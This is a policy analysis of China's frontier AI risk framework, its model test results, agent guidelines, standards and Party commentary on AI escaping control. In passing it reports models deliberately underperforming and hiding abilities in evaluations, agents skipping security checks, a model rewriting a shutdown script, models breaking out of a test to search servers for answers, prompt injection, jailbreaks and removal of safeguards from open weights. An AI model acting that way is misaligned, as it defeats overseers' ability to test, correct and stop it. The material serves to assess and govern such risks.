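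The biological result is less reassuring, because the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. They tested whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, what the models knew about dangerous biology and chemistry, and whether they refused improper requests. The researchers said a firmer answer would need detailed threat modelling. Until someone does that work, a cautious developer would treat such a model as yellow, though a less cautious one could object that nobody has shown it to be.

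Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion. The researchers were most concerned about unfair or hidden influence, often against the interests of the person being persuaded, but they counted any significant change of opinion as a success. A model could therefore score as well by making a good argument as by manipulating someone. The models' persuasiveness is a reason for concern, but the result doesn't show how often they were manipulative.

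The tests for strategic deception measured whether a model would contradict its own beliefs and whether it would deliberately underperform in an evaluation. Several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were in the yellow zone. This finding also makes other results less certain, because a model that hides its abilities could be placed in the green zone on the hacking tests.

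The green result for uncontrolled AI research provides little evidence of how close these models were to recursive self-improvement. As the laboratory describes it, the test measures whether a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing another. A model could pass by being honest and still be able to do a great deal of AI research.

The researchers did not assign collusion a zone because they considered it a systemic risk, which they could not assess from a model's capability alone. Safety scores for collusion, cyber offence and persuasion gradually declined in newer models. By the laboratory's AI-45° Law, the industry was moving in the wrong direction in three of the seven areas.

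The controlled deployment that the yellow zone calls for was also impractical for 13 of the 18 models, because anyone could already download them. The persuasion result came too late for these models and could only change how their developers released the next ones.

### The update of February 2026

Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 of the technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, on February 15, 2026. They tested 13 newer models and covered a much broader range of Chinese developers than the first report. The Chinese models were Moonshot's Kimi K2, MiniMax M2.1, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, Tencent's Hunyuan, and two models each from ByteDance and Alibaba. The foreign models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Google's open-weight Gemma 3. DeepSeek, which had two models in the first report, had none in the second.

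One reason for the update was how quickly agents were improving. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by the American evaluator METR that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. Roughly seven months had passed since the first report, so by that estimate agents could handle tasks about twice as long.

For the cyber tests, the researchers gave models the hacking challenges from the CyBench benchmark in an isolated computer system. Models that reasoned better in general also hacked better. They quickly solved easy and moderately difficult challenges, but consistently failed those that needed long-term planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). They also rarely recovered from mistakes, and usually succeeded on their first attempt or not at all.

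Models have since exceeded these limits. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In September, TC260 wrote that advanced models had repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks.

Liu and colleagues also expanded PACEbench, their test of attacks without human help, to 32 simulated environments. They used a similar set-up for defence, in which one AI team repeatedly attacks a system while another repairs it. This process fixed more vulnerabilities in their experiments. A small software company could use the same method on its own products, though an attacker could use the attacking team alone.

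In the persuasion tests, models tried to change the opinions of other models. Reasoning models were much better at this than the previous generation. The researchers then trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the change in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities. This training could protect an agent that negotiates with other agents, but it doesn't protect a person talking to a persuasive chatbot, because it only makes models harder to persuade.

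The new deception experiment is the most useful one for ordinary developers. The researchers found that a model can become dishonest across many subjects when only 1–5% of its training data is bad. Companies often adapt a base model with their own data and may not check every example, so they could make it less honest by accident. Reducing the share of bad examples afterwards improved honesty only slightly.

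Another set of tests covered what the laboratory calls "misevolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it learns from its own work. For example, an agent might remember that skipping a security check got a task done faster and then skip it every time. It might also build a faulty tool and keep using it. Telling agents to be careful gave only superficial protection. The researchers also observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that contact with other agents did not seem to make them less safe.

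The new self-replication scenario tests whether a model tries to copy itself to survive when its resources are limited and it is repeatedly threatened with termination. This is a more realistic danger than a model copying itself because someone told it to.

The update has no new biological or chemical tests, although the laboratory had been least sure of its result in this area. Its summary table also no longer assigns the zones, which connected the tests to the framework by determining what a developer should do next. A developer can read that reasoning models have become more persuasive, but cannot tell from the table whether GLM-4.7 needs controlled deployment.

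### Version 2.0 and models that anyone can download

Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. It keeps the lines, zones and E-T-C analysis of the first version. Many of its procedures still assume that the developer controls the model after release, which is not true of most leading Chinese models. Concordia AI and Zhipu wrote the companion document of November 2026 to address this.

Tse and colleagues first describe four groups that can misuse published weights: ordinary users who copy known tricks, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. The groups can help each other. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the modified model, which ordinary users can then download without any special skill. A safeguard that stops 99% of users therefore protects very little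 if the other 1% share their modified models.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which as few as ten unrelated training examples were enough to restore dangerous knowledge that a model had been made to forget. They consider it more promising to filter hazardous material out of the training data, as TC260 also advises, because a model cannot recover what it never learned. But they acknowledge that a model can still look the material up.

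The framework's advice on releasing open weights therefore depends on the model's zone. A developer can publish a green model in full only if modified copies would also be acceptably safe. For a yellow model, the developer should open access in stages, limit access to vetted researchers, or host the model while deciding whether to publish the weights. It should suspend or postpone the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, hosting platforms, security teams and other organisations have to limit the damage.

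The companion also adds societal resilience (R), which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm from AI. For instance, a model with some knowledge of biology does less damage if DNA suppliers check every order for dangerous sequences. A model crosses a threshold when its environment, threat sources and capabilities together exceed what society can absorb.

This makes sense for a service offered in one country, but published weights can be downloaded anywhere, including in countries where suppliers check nothing. A developer in Beijing would have to consider the least prepared country, because the graduate in the earlier example could order from abroad.

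The companion leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This reasoning was already questionable in the month the companion came out, when Concordia AI itself tested a DeepSeek model and found that it made far more attempts to rewrite a shutdown script without a hosted service's guardrails than with them. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control if future evidence supports it, and this result seems like a good reason to do so.

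### Has any developer adopted it?

No company has publicly adopted the whole framework as its own policy, but Zhipu has come closest. Three of its employees helped write the companion document, and its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 resembled the procedure for a yellow model. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Zhipu then widened access, including through a programming interface, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

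The release is a real change in behaviour, and Zhipu accepted a delay that the AIIA pledge did not require. It is less clear that the framework caused this change. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice without placing GLM-5.3 in a zone, and their source is Zhipu's own statement. They wrote the companion after the release, so the company may have helped turn something it had already done into a recommendation. The last stage was full publication, so staging gave defenders time to prepare but did not limit what people could do with the model afterwards.

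There is less evidence that other companies have used the framework. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence, two of the framework's seven test areas, without publishing the results. Western developers run similar tests, so this does not show that DeepSeek used the framework. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Neither company is known to have followed the framework in doing so.

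A Tsinghua University web page lists the first technical report, credited to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name the institutions. Since the report consists of tests, "adopted" could mean that other evaluators reused some of them, which would be useful but would not commit a developer to anything.

Developers may well find the tests easier to adopt than the thresholds, because a company can run tests without promising to act on the results. The laboratory has published DeepSafe, a toolkit with more than 25 datasets for testing models. The thresholds are more likely to spread through official standards. Zhou Bowen, who co-wrote the February 2026 report, could propose them in the TC260 working group he chairs.

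### How a score becomes a zone

The framework is weakest at turning test results into decisions. If a model correctly answers 80% of the questions about hazardous biology, an assessor cannot tell from that score alone whether the model is green or yellow. The assessor also has to judge who will use the model, what those people already know and whether the questions cover the skills that an attacker lacks. Benchmarks mostly measure capability, only one of the three parts of the E-T-C analysis.

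Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than separate tests for each part. This is reasonable, because a fixed cut-off could be badly wrong for an unusual model. But two careful reviewers could then place the same model in different zones, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong. A company under pressure to release the model would have a strong incentive to side with the more optimistic reviewer.

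Western frameworks share this problem. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, found that developers mostly don't explain why they chose their thresholds or how test results relate to the severity and likelihood of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because companies rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable". The Chinese framework's red lines are fairly specific about outcomes, but the phrase "lowering barriers" doesn't specify by how much.

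Comparing a model with what is already available does not fully solve this. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, including a third-party audit, for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. They recommend standardised tests for releases that match those models and lighter measures for releases well below them. Chinese releases usually trail the best closed models, so few would qualify for the audit even as their abilities grow. A model that could help with a biological weapon could still face a less demanding review because a closed American model was better at it.

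The closed model is also a poor baseline for misuse because its provider can block the graduate's account. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review their thresholds periodically in case risk has built up over successive releases, but they do not set a limit on the accumulated risk.

### Who makes the decision

Under the framework, the developer's own staff run the tests, a committee within the company reviews them, and its managers approve the release. These people know the model best, but they also gain the most from a green result. The framework would be more convincing if an outside body had to confirm the zone of any model near a yellow line. CAICT or another state-backed tester could do this, though no Chinese regulator currently requires it.

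Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own conflict of interest because it builds models as well as testing them. Neither technical report covers its models, so it has avoided judging itself, but it has also missed the chance to show how a developer applies the framework. It could have published the zone of one of its models, the safeguards it added and the name of the committee that approved the release. Other developers would have learned more from that than from more scores for Qwen or GPT.

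The laboratory is not fully neutral even when it tests other companies' models, since a red-zone result for a leading Chinese model would embarrass the laboratory's government backers and the industry it supports. There is no evidence that this influenced the results. The July 2025 report placed models, including Chinese ones, in the yellow zone for persuasion and warned of falling safety scores across the whole industry. Outsiders can also repeat many of the tests on the open-weight models, which is a better safeguard than trusting the laboratory.

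Concordia AI is independent of the state, but it now evaluates models from a company with which it co-wrote a framework. Its staff also contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which finds that frontier AI safety often departs from established risk management. In aviation or nuclear power, regulators normally check the operator's safety case and can refuse a licence. The published test for China's chatbot registration covers none of the framework's red lines.

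## Rules for AI agents, technical standards and a state safety benchmark

In May 2026, the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission issued China's first policy document on AI agents. It lists loss of control as a risk and calls for tools that can stop a misbehaving agent, but it contains no penalties. Technical standards could make such demands more precise, but in late 2026 most of those on frontier risk were still plans or drafts. An MIIT institute began building a safety benchmark in July, which mainly covers false output, data leaks and jailbreaks.

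### The OpenClaw warnings

The guidelines followed official warnings about OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer. OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026. On February 5, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions, according to Concordia AI. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that instructions hidden in a web page could cause the program to leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (Chinese users call the program "the lobster").

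These warnings were about everyday failures rather than catastrophes, but they reached far more people than a standards committee normally does. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed AIIA's separate commitments on agent safety in early February.

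### What the agent guidelines ask for

The three state bodies issued the guidelines on May 8. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has 38 numbered points. Ten are about safety and 19 promote particular uses, from farming to court work. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027, and the guidelines are partly meant to help reach that target.

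The passage most relevant to developers is a call for better ways to discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's "non-compliant" behaviour. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a fraudulent invoice contains hidden instructions to send the money to a new account. A monitor discovers the problem when it detects an unfamiliar account number, and intervenes by pausing the payment and asking an accountant. If the agent tries again, the system blocks it by cutting off its access to the bank. To recover, the company reverses any payments that went through and restores the supplier's records. Recovery is often the hardest step, since nobody can take back a confidential file that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

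In the Chinese text and English translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines mention these abilities in a paragraph about developing better software tools, without specifying who must build or use the tools. This is weaker than The Straits Times's report that the guidelines "require developers" to improve the abilities. A developer that sold an agent without any such tools would be ignoring national policy, but would not clearly be breaking a specific provision.

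### The user's final say

The guidelines divide decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. In the payments example, only an accountant might be allowed to change a supplier's bank details. The agent might need approval for large payments but sort invoices by itself. Users must keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over its autonomous actions.

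The three bodies did not assign specific actions to these groups, so developers have to decide whether an agent may delete files or approve a loan without asking. Having the final say also does little for users who cannot follow what the agent is doing. An agent might take thousands of small steps in an hour, and an accountant who learns of a harmful step the next morning can only try to repair the damage.

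This principle does not protect against users who want to do harm, because they also have the final say over their agents. A separate point on misuse calls for stronger management to prevent automated attacks, fraud and privacy violations.

### "Loss of operational control"

The guidelines list "loss of operational control" among the security risks of agents, along with data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official used a similar phrase, *xingwei shikong* (行为失控, "loss of control over behaviour"), and attributed the risk to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions.

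Neither text defines the term, which could cover both an agent that deletes the wrong folder and one that resists shutdown. The proposed response is research into security technology and testing. The three bodies promise only to "explore" a system for evaluating agents.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think American warnings about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can switch it off. The argument is good for an ordinary office agent, which cannot spend money without access to an account. It is less convincing for an agent that obtains permissions nobody gave it or disables its shutdown script. Four months later, TC260 described both behaviours in version 3.0 of its framework, which also has an appendix on agents. The argument fails for a downloaded model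 whose user sets no limits.

### What force the guidelines have

The document's formal title calls it "implementation opinions", a kind of policy document that tells government bodies what to work on. It has no effective date, and many of its verbs are "explore", "support" and "encourage". Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as "high-level opinions" that prepare the way for regulation.

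The rules are strictest for sensitive sectors and key industries. The cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators will decide where companies in these fields may use agents, and will apply filing requirements, tests and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For office work and entertainment, the government relies on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow the rules of the platforms that distribute agents.

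This division depends on where people use an agent rather than on what the agent can do. It sensibly puts a hospital's diagnostic agent under more scrutiny than one that books restaurants, but a general office assistant that was excellent at hacking could fall under the lighter rules. Recalls also cannot work for agents that run on downloaded weights.

### How a standard becomes binding

The guidelines also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. A national standard usually begins as an entry in a committee's plan. An organisation proposes a project, and the Standardization Administration of China decides whether to approve it. A drafting group, which often includes companies, writes a draft and publishes it for comment. After the committee revises and reviews the draft, the state authorities publish the final version and set the date it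 takes effect.

Companies must meet mandatory standards, whose codes begin with GB, and may not sell products or services that fall short of them. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, are not binding, but regulators can make them hard to ignore, as they did when they linked the 2025 chatbot standard to registration. MIIT's technical committee writes industry standards, which rank below national ones. TC260's practice guides are less formal still, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as practical guidance "rather than binding regulation".

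Frontier risks can be dropped as standards are developed, as happened with TC260's early warnings to chatbot developers about deception and self-replication. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, still dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks.

China's rules for labelling AI-generated content are the most developed. They include a mandatory standard, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling, along with new sector-specific rules, as a main driver of stricter enforcement in 2026. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a video has a label than whether a model would hide its abilities from a tester.

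### The standards that mention frontier risk

TC260's draft plan of January 2025 covers 24 current and future standards. Several of the future standards concern frontier risk, including an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" meant to address loss of control. Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was drafting it. The table gives the latest known status of this and related work.

| Plan or document | What it covers on frontier risk | Status |
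|---|---|---|
| TC260's AI Safety Standards System, January 2025 | Loss of control, alignment, risk assessment, agents, guardrails and misuse for cyberattacks | Draft plan, with no update by spring 2026 |
| MIIT committee's standards plan, March 2025 | Interpretability, risk classification and agent safety | Draft plan, with standards due around 2027 or 2028 |
| TC260's standard for grading AI applications | Would build on the framework's five risk levels, the highest being "extremely serious" | TC260 sought drafters in September 2025 and made it a priority for 2026 |
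| TC260's agent standards | Limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene | Eight proposed in spring 2026, six of them for the next one to two years |
| TC260's emergency response guide, September 2025 | Brief mention of AI-assisted hacking | Published, not binding |

The agent standards come from a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats. Concordia AI found that the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Its measures to restrict autonomy and let people intervene suggest some concern about loss of control. A basic security framework for agents will probably come first.

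TC260's working group on AI safety has plenty of people to draft standards. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended its meeting in Shanghai on May 12–13 and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI, which specialises in frontier risk, has joined the group and so has a chance to influence the standards.

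Official counts of AI standards give little information about frontier risk. In August 2026, MIIT's vice minister Xin Guobin said that China had nearly 200 key AI standards (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). Three months later, the market regulator said China had led work on 78 international ones. Of these, 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities (Xinhua, 2026, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*). The regulator also announced an international guideline on generative AI risks that China wrote with several other countries, but its examples were deepfakes and model poisoning.

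In early November, an official at the state planning agency said the government planned broader safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, including Bloomberg's. The summary says that one aim is to keep increasingly capable AI from escaping human control, and that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are likely to be covered. It includes neither the text of the standards nor a timetable.

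### Third-party testing

Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, The Straits Times reports. Outside organisations and security researchers could also test and audit open models under these standards. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

In the agent guidelines, outside testing is mostly a service to the market. Testers would examine an agent's functions, performance, quality and compliance, and recognise one another's results, so that customers, such as a hospital choosing between two agents, could compare products. This would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because the guidelines do not require developers to commission tests of dangerous capabilities or to wait for the results before release. A developer that chooses and pays its own tester also has a reason to avoid the strictest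 one.

### Ethics review before a project starts

The registration rules cover only services for the public, but the ethics measures of April 2026 also apply to research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this exception. Some high-risk projects need a further review by experts.

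An institution can pay an outside centre to do the reviews, but the same centre may not carry out both reviews of a project, which helps prevent conflicts of interest. CAICT is considering setting up such a centre and is also working on standards for assessing ethical risk.

These standards could matter a good deal for frontier risk. A committee might ask whether a planned model could help someone make a biological weapon, and refuse to approve the training run until the developer had suitable safeguards. But it might instead treat ethics as a matter of bias and privacy and never raise the question. Concordia AI's account of the final measures does not mention a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, and many committees will consist of the developer's own people.

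### The MIIT benchmark of July 2026

The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, began recruiting companies and experts on July 13, 2026, to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. It argued that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standardised platform for compliance testing (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

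The benchmark will measure content safety, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated tools will feed models large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures, and people will oversee the process. Chen's article mentions hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) as main targets.

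None of this directly measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or escape human control. The planned benchmark and the 2025 registration standard both cover 31 risks in five categories, so the centre has probably adopted the standard's list, which omits all three dangers.

The jailbreak tests are somewhat relevant to misuse. If a tester tricks a model into answering a question about nerve agents, the model's safeguards are too weak. But the test does not show whether the answer would help someone make a nerve agent. It also means little for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

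CAICT, which also belongs to MIIT, has a more relevant benchmark. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added a frontier safety category that includes deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT's published results for 2025 had covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models.

CAICT has been slower to use the new category. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks in the benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. CAICT's published results do not name the models, so a developer with a poor score faces little public pressure to improve.

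### Emergency plans and the Cybersecurity Law

The national emergency plan of February 2025 guides the government's response to disasters but sets no safety tests for developers. TC260's more practical emergency guide, published that September, advises companies to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their systems for problems and report significant incidents to regulators. It grades incidents on four levels. The most serious includes, for example, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

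The guide covers three types of incident: harmful content, data security and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. According to Concordia AI, it treats a model that teaches hacking as a content problem. An agent that broke out of a test environment and attacked another company would not clearly belong to any of the three types. But a developer that had followed the guide would at least have a response team and know which regulator to call.

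Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, the AI provision the legislature added on October 28, 2025, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. These are tasks for the government rather than developers.

### Plans for an AI law

China has no dedicated AI law in force, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, and official signals about one have been mixed. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation. But two state media articles that April argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In August, the foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating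 research into broader legislation.

Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have gone further than the government. They propose that developers of foundation models monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control. The same requirements would apply to agents. Chinese law does not currently impose this kind of duty, and this remains an academic proposal.

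Some people in industry also want more caution. In a 2025 article in the journal Science, DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, Alibaba's Fu Hongyu and their co-authors acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models. They urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of their frontier systems.

### What binds a developer today

In December 2026, a developer's main duties and the principal non-binding requests are as follows.

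| Measure | Binding? | Effect on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and registration of public services | Yes | Regulators can delay a launch, but the published test omits catastrophic capabilities |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | Makes some deception easier to spot |
| Ethics review of AI projects | Yes | Could cover dangerous capabilities if the committee asks about them |
| Rules for AI companions, in force since July 15, 2026 | Yes, for services that offer continuous emotional interaction | Providers must intervene when a user is in serious danger, such as when considering suicide |
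| Tools to discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour | No general duty | Could limit damage from an agent that acts on its own |
| Third-party tests for dangerous capabilities | No | Could reveal a danger before release |
| TC260's framework and emergency guide | No | Offer advice on loss of control and a basis for handling incidents |

Suppose a company discovers that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. To offer the model as a public chatbot in China, the company must register it, and the authorities could hold it back. If the company only wants to publish the weights, no AI-specific rule clearly requires it to test for this ability, report the result or keep the model private. The Science article described Chinese regulation as exempting the open-sourcing of models. The ethics measures have since added a review at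 the start of the project, when the finished model's abilities may still be unknown.

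## What China's leaders and Party press say about AI escaping control

Before 2026, Chinese warnings that AI might escape human control came mostly from scientists and from technical bodies such as TC260. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control, and in November the Communist Party's main theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither Xi nor the journal asked developers to slow down. The Chinese government rejected an American company's proposal to do so, and some Chinese companies openly say they want to build models that improve themselves.

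### Why official wording matters

Officials repeat phrases from Xi's speeches when they write plans, draft rules and hand out money, although a speech does not bind companies as a law does. Since July 2026, a provincial cyberspace official who wants to ask a developer how it would stop a runaway agent can cite Xi as well as TC260's voluntary framework, and the company's managers will find Xi much harder to ignore than the framework.

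The leaders' phrases reappear in the Party press. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), Zhong Yan (2026) listed the three systems the Politburo had called for fifteen months earlier, in the same order: technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Zhong also repeated Xi's phrase about human control within days of Xi's speech.

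Official sources differ a good deal in authority. The table runs roughly from the most authoritative to the least.

| Kind of source | Example | What it tells officials and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | Plenum of July 2024 | Tasks for the whole government |
| Speech by Xi | World AI Conference, July 2026 | Phrases that officials are expected to repeat |
| Politburo study session | Session on AI, April 2025 | A priority of the top leadership |
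| Minister's signed article | Chen Yixin, September 2026 | What one powerful ministry worries about |
| Article in *Qiushi* | "Intelligence explosion", November 2026 | What the Party's theorists consider sound, depending on the author |
| Commentary on *Qiushi*'s website or in a sister journal | Zhong Yan, July 2026 | An acceptable view, with less weight behind it |
| Scholar's interview in a Party newspaper | Zeng Yi, January 2026 | A view that editors will print, even if it isn't policy |

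Study sessions, at which an outside expert lectures China's leaders, can signal which issues the leaders consider important, according to CSIS, an American think tank. The importance of an article in *Qiushi*, a Party journal, is harder to judge because the journal prints several kinds. *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition*, from Tracking People's Daily, describes an issue with one article by the journal's editorial department and another by the computer scientist Sun Maosong on how language models affect knowledge. An official would normally give more weight to the editorial department's article.

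Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that scientists and other thinkers also help shape Chinese policy, and that Beijing's officials do not fully control companies. TC260's technical experts adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle ten months before Xi spoke about human control.

### From the plenum to Xi's speech

The Central Committee's July 2024 decision, a very long programme of reforms, included a single line calling for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. It did not specify which dangers regulators should look for.

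The Politburo session of April 2025 was more specific about risk and addressed emergency response, but Xi also used it to talk about technological rivalry. Johnson (2025) recounts that he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The session was Xi's first major intervention on AI in nearly seven years and came a few months after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous.

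That mixture has continued. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned about AI-assisted weapons in July 2025. But *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu Xiaohui, 2026), his article for Party readers in *Qiushi* the following May, was about the frontier of AI and the competition over it.

Zhong lists four points that Xi made at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The first was openness and innovation, and the second was stronger awareness of risk, to keep AI "safe and controllable". The other two were exchange between civilisations and global governance. The Straits Times reported that Xi said the authorities should watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI, and that AI should "always remain under human control". Premier Li Qiang, who ranks below Xi, had said much the same about human control at the previous year's conference.

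The word "derivative" may be significant because Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, uses it for agents that take actions people neither expect nor authorise, even though the technology itself has no fault. He explained this in a lecture covered in Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险* (2026). Fang added that an agent needs no consciousness to be dangerous, because it will treat human intervention as an obstacle if its goal outweighs its constraints. Xi may have meant something broader, such as effects on jobs.

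Zhong's July 24 commentary described how two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a cybersecurity test that month and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The models were looking for material about the test. Zhong compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

Zhong concluded that loss of control was a real risk and no longer science fiction, and asked leading companies to develop AI prudently and add the necessary guardrails. But the commentary also blamed the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. A Chinese developer could easily have read the commentary as a warning about other companies' models.

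### A minister's warning about American models

On September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in the CAC's journal. He listed six risks, the first being that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). His main example was hostile forces using AI to invent political rumours cheaply and in large quantities.

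He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Such models find software flaws and write code to exploit them much faster than people can, and Chen considered this a danger to China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, writes that the ministry is also concerned about weapons development and espionage.

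Chen therefore took frontier capabilities seriously, but the dangers he stressed came from people using AI against China, rather than from models deceiving their developers. His article is weak evidence that the security services worry about loss of control, and much stronger evidence that they worry about cyberattacks and dissent.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen wanted China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks. This proposal could affect developers more than anything else he wrote, because his ministry has real power. The system might include tests for dangerous capabilities, or it might mainly tighten control over content.

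### The *Qiushi* article

*Qiushi* published the strongest warning on November 16, 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal raised the possibility of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI develops goals at odds with human expectations and threatens human survival.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The contrast with an earlier essay for Party readers supports him. In June, five months before *Qiushi* described AI with its own goals, its sister journal *Red Flag Manuscript* published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), which called AI a tool of production with no will of its own. Yang described panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic errors.

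The scenario *Qiushi* chose is also unusual. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that Chinese scientists who expect AI to improve itself mostly do not expect a rapid explosion driven by software alone, the faster and more frightening possibility that *Qiushi* raised.

On a more cautious reading, the article gave the journal's own view. It did not announce a policy or call for slower development, and one article in *Qiushi* does not commit the leadership to anything. Some Chinese readers also take the key term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which could just be very fast progress. The difference in translation doesn't matter much, because the warning about human survival is alarming either way.

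Regulators also knew the idea already from TC260's framework. The *Qiushi* article brought it from technical documents to the Party's general readership.

The two readings are compatible. The article changed what Party officials can safely say about AI, but so far it has not affected developers' obligations. It appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may also have wanted China to look serious about safety before the talks.

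Other writers in the Party press had already discussed stronger measures. In January, the *People's Daily* published Peng Fei's interview with Zeng Yi, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), about superintelligence and an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing it. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Zeng's opinion was unsurprising, but it is notable that the Party's main newspaper was willing to print it.

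Fan Yaolin (2026), who works at an MIIT research centre, took a position between Zeng's and the usual official one. He argued in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, published in the *Guangming Daily*, that people who chase benchmark scores and people who call for a pause both make the mistake of arguing about how capable AI should become. He thought they should first ask whether people can observe an AI system, trace its actions and constrain it. He doubted that guardrails added from outside would be enough, since a model can pretend to behave and an attacker needs to find only one way round them.

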